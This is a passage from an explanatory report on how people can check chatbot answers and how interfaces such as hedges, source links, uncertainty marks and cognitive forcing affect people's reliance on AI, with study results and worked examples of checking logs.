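The fifth experiment recorded people's search terms. When they pasted the headline or web address of a false article, 77% of searches returned at least one unreliable news site in the top ten results, compared with 21% of other searches. One article warned of an "engineered famine". Searches with that phrase returned unreliable sites 63% of the time, and searches with "famine" alone never did. People chose their own search terms, and those who were less skilled online were more likely to paste the headline, but the famine example suggests that the wording made a difference.

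Searching doesn't always backfire. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, the average credibility rating that 104 people gave the content of misleading videos fell from 2.2 to 1.9 after they searched. Aslett and colleagues found no increase in false belief among people whose results came only from very reliable sites.

This suggests checking a chatbot's answer by searching for the question and leaving the answer out. Searching for "mirror self-recognition animals by year" is more likely to bring up the earlier dolphin study than searching for "elephants first animal to recognise themselves in mirror", which favours pages that say elephants were first. This advice is an inference, because the experiments studied how people searched for news, not how they checked chatbots.

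### Explanations from a model

Reading a model's explanation is quicker than reading sources. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) compared the two by having 80 people each judge 20 claims that other people had written to be deceptive. Some saw ten passages from Wikipedia. Others saw either GPT-3.5's verdict and explanation, based on the same passages, or two explanations, one for the claim and one against it. GPT-3.5's verdict was right for 78% of the claims.

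| What people saw | Correct when the model's verdict was right (%) | Correct when the model's verdict was wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 61 | 49 |
| Wikipedia passages | 79 | 54 |
| Model's explanation | 87 | 35 |
| Passages and explanation | 87 | 43 |
| Explanations for both sides | 73 | 56 |

The columns divide the claims by the model's verdict, even for people who never saw it. Overall, explanations and passages led to about the same accuracy (74% and 73%), but explanations took one minute per claim and passages took two and a half. At the rates in the table, explanations would lead to higher accuracy than passages whenever the model was right more than about 70% of the time. Current models easily exceed that rate on ordinary questions.

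A check is meant to find the cases where the model is wrong. In those cases, people who read the model's explanation did worse than people who saw only the claim, and adding the passages didn't reliably fix this. Explanations both for and against a claim reduced overreliance, but people then got fewer claims right when the single verdict would have been correct.

People who caught a wrong explanation most often noticed that it contradicted itself. For example, GPT-3.5 was given the true claim that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. It called the claim false, then stated that he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx, New York. Checking whether the reasons support the verdict can therefore expose an error, though a consistent explanation can still be wrong.

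The two-sided explanations sometimes showed which fact to look up. In those for a claim about the baseball manager Joe Torre, he was third in career wins on one side and fifth on the other. A reader could easily go wrong by picking the more convincing side, but looking up the ranking would have settled the question, since he was fifth.

### A second model

Asking a second model catches mistakes that only the first one makes, but not the many mistakes that models share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

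*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models shared more errors when they came from the same developer or had the same underlying design. Accurate models also shared more errors with one another, so better models don't necessarily make better checks on each other.

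Suppose two models are each wrong 10% of the time, and when the first is wrong, the second is also wrong half the time. If they give the same wrong answer in 87% of the cases where both are wrong, an answer they agree on still has about a 5% chance of being wrong. If their errors were independent, the chance would be about 1%. Disagreement is much more useful, because when the models disagree, the first is wrong about 53% of the time. That is a strong reason to check, although it doesn't show which model to believe. The quiz by Yazan and colleagues gave only weak evidence that consulting other AI sources helps.

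A second model is more likely to expose an error if it comes from another developer and is given the question without the first answer. When *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* showed Nemotron a wrong answer, worded as a confident statement from an assistant, the model got 102 questions wrong that it had otherwise answered correctly, and 18 right that it had otherwise missed.

A second model may also be too weak to judge some work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested those two models and four others on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met Epoch AI's standard for its employees. The study tested how well the models did the work, not how well they judged it, but a model that can't meet a standard may also fail to detect when another model's work falls short of it.

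A second model may be most useful for suggesting checks that a person can carry out. It might suggest a date that breaks the leap-year function, or point to a clause that contradicts a summary of a contract. The user can then run the test or read the clause without having to trust either model.

### When no affordable check exists

When the source is unavailable or an expert would cost more than the question is worth, a partial check may still be possible. Someone who has a model translate a letter into a language they can't read can ask a different model to translate it back without showing it the original. A wrong date or a missing "not" would probably show up, though an insulting tone might not. Someone with a chatbot's translation of an unpublished medieval charter can test the same model on a similar charter that has a reliable published translation. If it does badly, they have good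 reason not to rely on the first translation.

A reader can check a few randomly chosen statements from a long answer. If one statement in ten is wrong, checking five will find an error only about 41% of the time, so finding no errors is weak reassurance. If any of the five is wrong, the reader has good reason to distrust the rest of the answer.

The reader can also choose an action that works whether or not the answer is right. A traveller who can't confirm whether a visa takes two weeks or six can apply at least six weeks ahead. If no such action exists and a mistake would be serious, the reader can treat the answer as a lead to follow up but shouldn't base the decision on it. Anyone who passes the answer on should say that it's an unchecked answer from a chatbot, because the next reader will otherwise assume that somebody checked it.

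## Interface designs that prompt checking where it is needed

Chatbot designers can influence which answers readers check by changing either the answer readers see or the steps they go through before accepting it. A good design leads people to reject more wrong answers without rejecting many more right ones, and prevents enough errors to justify the time it takes.

In most experiments on such designs, the system was wrong on at least a quarter of the questions, because researchers need many errors to study. Current models are wrong less often on ordinary questions, and a design that helps with an unreliable system can do harm with a reliable one.

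### Hedging

The simplest change is to have the model express doubt in words. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source, including the web. Most also saw answers, four right and four wrong, that the researchers had taken from Microsoft's Copilot and presented as coming from a fictional search engine. For two groups, half of the answers opened with a hedge, which was either in the first person, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", or impersonal, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other.

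People agreed with 80.9% of the answers when they saw no hedges, 77.6% when they saw impersonal hedges and 74.8% when they saw first-person hedges. Their accuracy was 63.9% without hedges and 72.8% with first-person hedges. With impersonal hedges it was 67.9%, an improvement that could be due to chance.

| | Correct when the model was right (%) | Correct when the model was wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
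| No model | 77.9 | 64.7 |
| Model that never hedged | 88.5 | 33.0 |
| First-person group, answers without a hedge | 92.2 | 43.6 |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 89.2 | 52.0 |
| Impersonal group, answers without a hedge | 94.8 | 32.8 |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 83.1 | 48.0 |

The group that saw first-person hedges caught more errors than people who saw no hedges, even in answers without one. Seeing some hedges may have made them more careful with every answer. Impersonal hedges had a larger effect on the answers that carried them, but they led people to reject more right answers as well as more wrong ones. Kim and colleagues treat this breakdown as exploratory, so the smaller differences in the table deserve little weight.

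Hedging didn't detectably change how long people took overall, but it made them less willing to use the system. Their willingness averaged 2.91 on a five-point scale with first-person hedges and 3.25 without hedges. People who had no model were the most accurate, at 74.2%, which is unsurprising given that the model was wrong half the time.

Hedges placed at random can make people more careful, but they can't help people tell which answers to check. Steyvers and colleagues found that wording matched to the model's internal confidence works better. Still, hedges are useful only if users notice them, and in the real conversations that Biswas and Lin analysed, users hardly responded to wording that expressed doubt.

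### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people hard factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. A fictional model called Theta answered each question and was right half the time. Some answers came alone, while others came with a one-paragraph explanation, three links to sources, or both. The researchers chose questions that most people had got wrong in a pilot test, so Theta's wrong answers seemed more plausible than its right ones.

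| What came with the answer | Correct when the model was right (%) | Correct when the model was wrong (%) | Confidence when the model was wrong (1–7) | Minutes spent when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2 | 21.8 | 4.92 | 0.89 |
| Explanation | 78.2 | 17.2 | 5.47 | 1.05 |
| Sources | 73.4 | 31.8 | 5.43 | 1.39 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9 | 23.1 | 5.61 | 1.44 |

Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources made them accept more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones, but added 10 to 30 seconds per question. People caught the most errors when they had sources without an explanation. When they had both, they accepted more right answers and rated those answers as better justified.

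Most people got this benefit without opening a source; 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source got 37.0% of the questions right, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open them and 19.5% for those who had no links. People who open links may be more careful in other ways, so clicking may explain only part of the difference. Even people who opened a source got 63% of these questions wrong, although the links were real and mostly accurate.

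Links also made people more confident. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, adding links raised participants' average confidence from 4.92 to 5.43, although they still got about two thirds of the questions wrong. One participant wrote that answers with sources felt "more credible", and others treated a missing link as a warning sign. The review by Blanchard and colleagues distinguishes features that make an answer easier to check from features that make it look more authoritative. A link can do both, and which effect is stronger depends on whether the reader opens it.

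Contradictions in an explanation can also expose an error. Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People agreed with an answer 69.7% of the time when its explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it didn't. With only three contradictory explanations, differences between the questions may explain part of this gap. Kim and colleagues suggest using software to find and highlight contradictions. This seems promising because a reader can confirm a contradiction without an outside source, yet most people who saw one accepted the answer anyway.

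### Marking doubtful passages

A hedge at the start of an answer doesn't show which part is doubtful. *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023) tested coloured marks on individual numbers. Participants were shown pairs of cars and asked to pick the one with more cargo space relative to its length.

Their first experiment showed why marks might help. Its 90 participants used either an ordinary search engine or a search tool running GPT-3.5. The tool cut the average time per choice from 3.4 minutes to 1.6, and both groups were about equally accurate on four routine choices. On the fifth, the tool tended to give one car's cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down. People with the search engine chose correctly 93% of the time, compared with 47% for those with the tool. Nobody who saw the oddly small figure asked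 about it again.

In the second experiment, 120 people used a similar tool running GPT-3. Some saw figures in red if the model had given them a probability of 50% or less. Others also saw the remaining figures in green. On the hard choice, 26% of people without marks chose correctly, compared with 53% with red marks and 58% with both colours. The marks made no noticeable difference on the routine choices. People rated the tool slightly lower with marks, but the differences could be due to chance.

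The marks worked by getting people to ask again. Among people who began the hard choice by asking for the whole comparison, 15 of the 31 who saw marks asked a useful follow-up question, compared with 2 of the 19 who did not see them. However, the researchers had set up the tool to give an unreliable first answer and correct later ones. In ordinary use, the model may give a wrong figure a high probability, or repeat the mistake when asked again.

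Uncertainty marks that come straight from a model can have quite different effects. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), 192 people answered eight hard medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini, and half of the model's answers were wrong. One group saw the model's uncertainty as a single score for the whole answer, another as a score for each step in a diagram of the reasoning, and a third as red shading on each uncertain word in the text. A fourth group saw no uncertainty information.

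Shading individual words made people agree with the model more often. The other two displays didn't raise agreement but made people less sure of their own answers. The diagram also led people to do fewer web searches and open fewer links, as if they were using its scores in place of an outside check. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

The two studies differ in ways that could explain the conflict. Spatharioti and colleagues marked only the figures that the choice depended on, and their marks mostly fell on errors. Villavicencio and colleagues shaded every kind of word, and a word can score as uncertain just because the same fact could be phrased in several ways. They also chose the answers without regard to how good the uncertainty scores were, because they wanted to reproduce the overconfidence of real models. Readers who see a few red words may also assume that the rest is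 correct. Red marks are therefore worth adding only if someone has tested whether they fall on errors.

### Showing how much of a text has support

A display can show how many of a text's claims have sources instead of marking doubt. In *Beyond "Made with AI"*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a sidebar that listed the sources and showed how many claims were verified, such as "5/5". Each of 81 people rated three short texts, on silk, matcha tea and quantum computing, from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). Some of the texts were made up, including one about a "Hua Dynasty" that never existed.

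| | Average rating of true texts | Average rating of invented texts |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 5.78 | 6.28 |
| A "Made with AI" label | 6.70 | 5.04 |
| Sidebar with verified claims | 8.08 | 3.93 |

The sidebar had the largest effect, but it was always correct because the researchers set it by hand. The topics may also account for some of the difference. The "Made with AI" label was the same on true and invented texts, so it couldn't help readers tell them apart, yet ratings of the two still differed by 1.66 points. The only invented text in that condition was about quantum computing, and people may have found it less believable than the others. Similarly, the only invented text in the sidebar condition was about matcha.

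A real sidebar would need software to verify claims. Zhang and colleagues built a version that splits a text into separate claims and searches the web for each one. It gives more weight to reputable sites and to pages that share the claim's key terms. It also has the model answer the same question five times and lowers the score if the answers contradict each other.

On 200 answers, 41 of them wrong, the score's discrimination between right and wrong answers was only 0.535. The count of supported claims by itself did no better than chance (0.47), because many web pages support popular misconceptions. Checking for contradictions between the five answers did slightly better (0.60). The process took 17 to 26 seconds on average, depending on the kind of question. If readers trusted such a sidebar as much as participants trusted the perfect one, it would raise and lower their confidence almost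 at random.

### Making people think before they accept

Other designs change what people do before they can see or accept an answer, without changing the answer itself. Researchers call this *cognitive forcing*. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and a "diagnostic time-out", a pause before a doctor settles on a diagnosis.

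Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three cognitive forcing designs with 199 people. Participants looked at photos of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and replaced it with a similar-tasting one with fewer. A simulated AI suggested answers with explanations, but its suggestions were wrong for a quarter of the meals. Some people saw each suggestion immediately. With the forcing designs, others had to answer first and then could revise, had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or saw it only if they pressed a button.

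| | Found the right ingredient, all meals (%) | Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42 | 49 |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 56 | 8 |
| Cognitive forcing | 57 | 27 |

When the AI was wrong, forcing cut the share of people who followed it from 64% to 48%. But people still did much worse than those who had no AI, and forcing barely changed accuracy across all meals. The AI was wrong on three of every 12 scored meals, so the averages imply that when it was right, people found the right ingredient about 72% of the time without forcing and 67% with it. This five-point loss is a rough estimate and could be due to chance, but it would explain why catching more errors didn't raise overall accuracy.

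The three forcing designs didn't differ detectably from one another. People rated them as more complex than the ordinary designs (2.95 compared with 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also gave them slightly lower ratings for trust and preference, though those two differences could be due to chance. People who liked or trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so a company that chose its design by user satisfaction could pick the one whose users miss the most errors.

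Buçinca and colleagues also measured *need for cognition*, how much a person enjoys mental effort. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of perfect replacements from 2% to 11% among people high in this trait. Among people low in it, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. But both groups improved by a similar amount at finding the ingredient (from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%), so the extra benefit for people who enjoy thinking was mainly on the harder part of the task, replacing the ingredient.

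Later tests have given mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which three forcing designs failed to make 373 people less biased by an AI's advice on whether psychiatric patients would become violent. The designs helped least among people low in need for cognition, who are less inclined to enjoy effortful thinking. *Who Does What?* (2026) describes designs for language models that have users read the material, highlight parts of it or form their own view first. It also warns that forcing can sometimes make people more likely to defer to a machine.

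*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) reports a test of three changes to how a language model's advice is presented: adding a standing disclaimer, highlighting uncertain words, and giving reasoning that implies the answer without stating it. Four hundred people answered questions from the American law school admission test or estimated quantities in pictures, first alone and then again after seeing the advice. The changes reduced overreliance but generally didn't improve people's judgement about when to rely on the model. In some cases, people became more confident after wrongly accepting or rejecting the advice.

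### Making the check cheaper

Forcing designs add effort, but an interface can instead make checking easier. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) argue that overreliance is partly "a strategic choice" in which people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from a right answer. In their experiments, explanations reduced overreliance when the task was hard enough to make reading them worthwhile. Explanations that were harder to understand increased overreliance, and a bonus for right answers reduced it. According to *AI Watchdog*'s summary of the five studies, which had 731 participants, explanations helped only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task.

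The formula for when a check is worth making gives the same result. If a mistake wastes ten minutes, a one-minute check that repairs 80% of errors is worth making when the chance of error is above 15%. If a better interface cuts the check to 15 seconds, that threshold falls to about 5.5%. When the chance of error is between those two figures, people who were right to skip the slower check would have good reason to make the faster one, even if the interface didn't warn or delay them.

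*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* compares the two approaches fairly directly. In one study, 264 people looked for the shortest route through a network, and in the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Each saw a suggested solution with a full explanation, a partial one that left them to work out the rest, or none. Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with none, but full explanations reduced it more. This makes sense for tasks like these, where a full explanation lets people test the suggestion quickly, for example by adding up the length of a route.

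A full explanation doesn't help in this way if the reader has to take its facts on trust. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had people check details that an AI had supposedly extracted from news articles about threatened animals, such as what technology a study had used. About 30% of the details were wrong. One answer said that researchers had used drones with thermal cameras, but the article described motion-activated cameras on the ground. People checked each detail against the whole article, the three most relevant paragraphs, or a language model's explanation.

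Both the paragraphs and the explanations saved time. People who saw the paragraphs were about as accurate as those with the whole article, but those who saw the explanations accepted more answers and caught fewer errors. The researchers had told the model to justify each answer, which probably made its explanations more misleading than neutral ones. The researchers suggest sending people to the whole source for complicated answers, since three paragraphs may leave out something important.

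### What chatbots offered in 2026

Several ordinary products already have versions of these features. Warnings that the system can make mistakes are "ubiquitous" on the major platforms, according to Villavicencio and colleagues. Irons and colleagues note that Google and Perplexity link to full sources, while Elicit, a tool for researchers, shows passages that closely match its answer. The experiments suggest that Elicit's approach should make checking easiest, because readers don't have to search for the relevant sentence.

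Assistants have also begun to ask questions before answering. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng et al., 2026) cites OpenAI and Anthropic documentation for this feature and tests its effect on 180 people. Each person used an assistant for three everyday decisions, such as planning a trip to New York or choosing a smart lock. The instructions listed requirements, and two of the three replies each broke one requirement. For example, the lock had to be installed within a week, so a reply with a later date was wrong. People could find every mistake by comparing the reply with their instructions.

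Half of the participants first answered two questions about their preferences, such as whether they wanted to install the lock themselves. They felt better understood and were more satisfied with the replies. But they spent less time reviewing the replies, asked for fewer changes, and accepted more replies unchanged, including ones with mistakes. They were especially likely to miss a mistake in a part of the decision that a question had covered. For example, someone who had said they wanted a professional installer and got one was more likely to overlook the late date.

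Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because the questions let the assistant match its replies to people's preferences. But a better match to preferences can't justify accepting a reply that breaks a stated requirement. An assistant could reduce this problem by listing the user's requirements beside its reply, each with the detail that is supposed to meet it. A user who saw "Installed within a week: 19 days" would easily notice the conflict. Zheng and colleagues didn't test this design, but it would make checking a reply against the requirements much quicker.

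People may need more help checking facts than checking requirements. In the pilot study, only one of 21 people noticed a factual error that contradicted a supporting source, while six noticed a broken requirement.

### Why warnings, links and delays often fail

A warning that appears on every answer doesn't help readers decide which answers to check, though it may remind them that errors happen. The disclaimer in the *To Rely or Not to Rely?* experiment did reduce overreliance, but participants were seeing it for the first time, and a regular user may see the same sentence thousands of times. Doctors who get too many automatic alerts develop what *Who Does What?* calls "alert fatigue". Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment by Spearing and colleagues in which advance warnings lowered people's trust in an AI system overall but didn't stop them from relying on particular misleading articles.

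Links fail for a different reason, which is that they reassure everyone who sees them but can help only if some readers open them. If the linked page doesn't support the claim, readers who never open it are worse off than with no link. A company can reduce this risk by automatically checking that the page contains the claim and by showing the relevant sentence beside the answer.

Delays and hedges can make people reject too many right answers. Lee's rule for challenging a model applies here too. If a design makes people *g* percentage points more accurate when the model is wrong and *l* points less accurate when the model is right, the design improves overall accuracy only if the model's accuracy is below *g* ÷ (*g* + *l*).

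| Change to the design | Gain when the model is wrong (points) | Loss when the model is right (points) | Helps if the model is right less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-person hedge on an answer | 8.4 | 3.0 | 74% of the time |
| Impersonal hedge on an answer | 15.2 | 11.7 | 57% |
| Sources without the explanation | 8.7 | 6.5 | 57% |
| Cognitive forcing | 19 | about 5 | about 79% |

These limits are rough, because some of the losses are small enough to be due to chance. But current models are right more often than this on many ordinary questions, so adding a hedge or a delay to every answer would probably make people less accurate. If a model is right 95% of the time overall but only 60% of the time on answers its software flags as doubtful, adding a first-person hedge to only the flagged answers should help. Whether this works in practice depends on how well the software picks out errors.

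Riva, an interviewee in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, says that consumers typically abandon systems that demand mental effort, even when the effort improves their decisions. Professionals in medicine or law may be more willing to make that effort.

### Choosing a design for two products

If a cooking assistant gets 3% of its answers wrong and each mistake wastes ten minutes, people lose 30 minutes to errors over 100 answers. A 30-second wait for each answer would add up to 50 minutes, so the delay would be a bad choice even if it prevented every error.

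Marking doubtful quantities could work better. Suppose the software marks five answers in 100, and these include half of the errors. About 30% of the marked answers are then wrong, compared with 1.6% of the rest. The same one-minute check has a threshold of 15%, so people should check the marked answers and accept the others, which saves about six minutes per 100 answers. If the marks were random, checking the marked answers would lose about five minutes, so the company should leave the marks out unless tests show that they identify errors. It should also link to the original recipe, which takes no time if people don't need it.

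Another example is a tool that gives pharmacists the dose of a medicine and is wrong 1% of the time. As before, we count an uncaught error as equivalent to losing 500 minutes, and wrongly doubting a correct dose as losing 20 minutes.

| Design | Minutes lost per 100 answers |
|---|---|
| Accept every dose | 500 |
| Look up every dose, one minute each | 240 |
| Show the relevant passage beside every dose, 20 seconds each | 173 |

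All three figures assume that a check catches 80% of errors and overturns 2% of right answers. The software should take the passage from a drug reference, searching by the drug's name and the patient's details. If it searched for text resembling the model's answer, it might find a passage that gives the same dose for a different condition.

The tool could also hide the model's dose until the pharmacist has read the passage and entered their own. If this takes another 20 seconds per answer, it adds 33 minutes per 100 answers, which is worthwhile if it raises the share of errors caught from 80% to at least 87%. The forcing designs of Buçinca and colleagues produced a larger improvement, but from a very low starting point, so the hospital would need to test the step with its own pharmacists. If the reference has no entry for the drug, the tool should withhold the model's dose and refer the pharmacist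 to a specialist, because the pharmacist would have no quick way to check it.

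## Building a checking habit and measuring it

Anyone can keep a record of which chatbot answers they trusted and which turned out to be wrong. Memory is a poor substitute, because people remember the errors they caught and never learn of most of the ones they missed.

### The routine

Before checking an answer, you can write down how likely you think it is to be right. If the chance of error is above the threshold for what is at stake, you check the answer. If it isn't, you roll a die and check anyway when you get a six. The die matters most for answers that feel certain, since nothing else would prompt you to check them. If you instead choose which of these answers to check, you may favour ones that look doubtful or are quick to look up, and the sample won't represent the rest.

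One in six is a starting point, and a team that gets hundreds of answers a week can check a smaller share. Each line of the log needs the date, the model and its settings, the kind of question, your confidence in the answer, whether you accepted it, and what any check found. Someone who asks thirty questions a day can limit the log to the answers they mean to act on.

Rating your confidence comes first in the routine because making a decision can change it. In one experiment by Colombatto and colleagues, people chose whether to get ChatGPT's advice. Those who took it became more confident in the AI, and those who declined it became more confident in themselves.

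It also helps to have someone else judge which answers were right. *The Aha! experience is associated with a drop in the perceived difficulty* reports an experiment in which people compared their own solutions with the correct ones. They sometimes marked wrong solutions as right, and those solutions had come with stronger Aha experiences than the wrong solutions they marked as wrong (average ratings of 3.29 and 2.44). A colleague who hasn't seen the confidence ratings can avoid this bias. Someone working alone can decide before each check what would count as failure.

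### A log of 100 answers

Suppose an adviser at a housing charity logs 100 answers from a chatbot, and a colleague later establishes which ones were right.

| | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Felt certain** | 72 | 8 | 90% |
| **Felt doubtful** | 12 | 8 | 60% |
| **All answers** | 84 | 16 | 84% |

The adviser's confidence discriminates, since the certain answers were right much more often than the doubtful ones. We can calculate discrimination as Steyvers and colleagues did, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. With only two levels of confidence, we average the share of right answers that felt certain (72 of 84, or 86%) and the share of wrong answers that felt doubtful (8 of 16, or 50%), which gives 0.68.

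Even so, half of the errors are among the answers that felt certain. An adviser who checks only when in doubt makes 20 checks and misses at least eight errors. The doubtful answers are still the best place to start, because 40% of them are wrong. Whether the certain ones are also worth checking depends on how much time a mistake would waste. About 10% of them are wrong, which is below the 15% threshold for checking when a mistake wastes ten minutes, but far above the 2.7% threshold when it wastes a day.

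Measuring calibration requires confidence to be stated as a number. Suppose the adviser wrote "95%" beside every certain answer and "50%" beside every doubtful one. Average confidence is then 86%, close to the 84% of answers that were right, but only because two errors partly cancel. The adviser was 5 points overconfident about the certain answers and 10 points underconfident about the doubtful ones. Weighting each gap by the number of answers gives a calibration error of 6 points.

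To measure overreliance and underreliance, the log also needs the adviser's final decisions, made after any checks.

| | Right, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Felt certain** | 71 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| **Felt doubtful** | 7 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| **All answers** | 78 | 6 | 9 | 7 |

The adviser accepted 9 of the 16 wrong answers, an overreliance rate of 56%, and rejected 6 of the 84 right answers, an underreliance rate of 7%. Dividing the nine accepted errors by all 100 answers would be misleading, because that figure would fall if the model improved, even if the adviser judged its answers no better.

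*Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), a field study of students using ChatGPT on quiz problems, shows the difficulty of measuring overreliance. Students ignored a correct suggestion and then answered wrongly in 14.6% of attempts, and followed an incorrect suggestion to a wrong answer in 4.1%. The paper concludes that the students did not overrely on ChatGPT. But both figures are shares of all attempts, so the second could be low just because ChatGPT was seldom wrong.

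Most people will never learn the truth about all 100 answers. Suppose the adviser checks all 20 doubtful answers and a random 20 of the 80 certain ones, and makes no mistakes in checking. On average, the adviser finds eight errors among the doubtful answers and two among the certain ones. Dividing 10 errors by 40 checks gives an error rate of 25%, which is too high because doubtful answers make up half of the checks but only a fifth of the log. Each certain answer checked represents four in the log, so the right estimate is 8 + (4 × 2), or 16 errors in 100.

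### How little a small sample proves

Suppose 30 random checks turn up no errors. If 10% of the answers were wrong, a run of 30 right ones would still happen about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰). Statisticians usually rule out an error rate only if it would produce such a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives this test solves

(1 − q)³⁰ = 0.05,

which gives q = 9.5%. Dividing 3 by the number of checks gives nearly the same answer and is easier to remember.

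| Random checks without an error | Highest error rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Getting below the 2.7% threshold takes 110 checks without an error. Someone who checks one answer in six would need about 660 answers to get there, so one person will rarely collect enough evidence to stop checking answers where a mistake would be serious. A team can get there faster by pooling its logs, provided its members use the same model for the same kind of question. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, and thirty checks on one narrow topic are weak evidence about the next.

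*Teaching Metacognition in Humans Versus Artificial Intelligence*, a teaching column from the Association for Psychological Science, suggests that students ask a chatbot four questions, get its confidence in each answer, and plot confidence against accuracy. The exercise introduces the idea well, but four points are too few to show whether a model is well calibrated.

The adviser's overreliance rate is also uncertain. The adviser accepted 9 of 16 wrong answers, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 33% to 77%. If the adviser accepts 6 of 16 in the next log, the drop could be due to improvement or luck.

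### When to start again

A log covers one model, with particular settings, on one kind of question. You need a new one when the model changes, when you turn web search or reasoning on or off, or when you move from, say, summarising letters to interpreting contracts. The old error rate can serve as a first guess, but it makes sense to check a larger share of answers until the new log has a few dozen results.

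Companies can also change a model without changing its name. Suppose random checks have found errors in 4% of answers over several months, and then three of the next ten are wrong. If nothing had changed, a result that bad would happen less than 1% of the time, so the adviser should start again.

### Practice with feedback

A log gives people feedback, and several experiments suggest that feedback improves judgement. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people judge whether an AI had correctly named the most common colour of dot in a short animation. There were equal numbers of each colour, so people had only the AI's stated confidence to go on. The AI was right half the time, and people learned after each of 50 judgements whether they had been correct. The experiment took about nine minutes.

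| How the AI stated its confidence | Correct in the first 10 judgements (%) | Correct in the last 10 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62 | 86 |
| Too high | 55 | 87 |
| Too low | 62 | 88 |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42 | 69 |

With the standard AI, people went from accepting 72% of its right answers to accepting 90%, while the share of wrong answers they accepted fell from 48% to 18%, so they had not simply become more suspicious. Reversed confidence was much harder to learn, and 44% of people who faced it were still at or below 60% accuracy in the last 20 judgements.

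Learning from a real chatbot would probably be slower. Someone who used this AI's confidence perfectly could have been right 97% of the time, and few chatbots give such a clear signal. Li and Steyvers didn't test people again later, so nobody knows how long the skill lasts.

Feedback can teach people how far to trust a source without teaching them which of its answers to trust. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, students learned the correct answer after each conversation with an AI adviser. When the adviser was always wrong, the share of disagreements in which it persuaded students fell from 56% to 35% over four questions. When it was always right, the share rose from 80% to 95%. On the fifth question, which the students felt unsure about, the adviser persuaded 76% of them when it was right and 82% when it was wrong, a difference that could be due to chance. Feedback and rewards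 together did help Shaw and Nave's participants tell right answers from wrong ones, but they could check the answers to those puzzles themselves.

Rating your confidence may achieve little unless you find out whether you were right. In *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, Ngai and Gilbert (2026) studied a memory game in which people could rely on memory for full points or set reminders for fewer points. Setting a reminder is like checking an answer, since people give up something to get a more reliable result. In the first experiment, with 164 people, one group predicted their score on five practice rounds and then saw how they had done. They went on to judge their memory more accurately and make better choices about reminders. A second experiment, with 416 people, found the same benefit, but making predictions without feedback didn't help.

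Better calibration doesn't always change what people do. Ngai and Gilbert describe an earlier experiment in which nine rounds of similar training made people's predictions much more accurate (d = 0.78) but didn't change their use of reminders. The newer experiments added a bonus for high scores and a more sensitive test, and either could explain the different result. All of the training was about people's own memory, and the tests came right after it.

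Training can also improve discrimination. Ngai and Gilbert cite work by Carpenter and colleagues, who gave people feedback on their confidence ratings, not on their answers. The benefit carried over from a visual task to an untrained memory task, though other researchers have criticised that finding. *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training* uses simulations to argue that merely learning to give higher ratings would not have produced this improvement.

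Checking claims with an AI may not make people better at checking them alone. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people judged claims more accurately while a chatbot helped them, but their accuracy without it declined over four weeks. This unassisted accuracy was measured just after they had used the chatbot, and the researchers suspect short-term dependence or fatigue.

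### Lessons about AI

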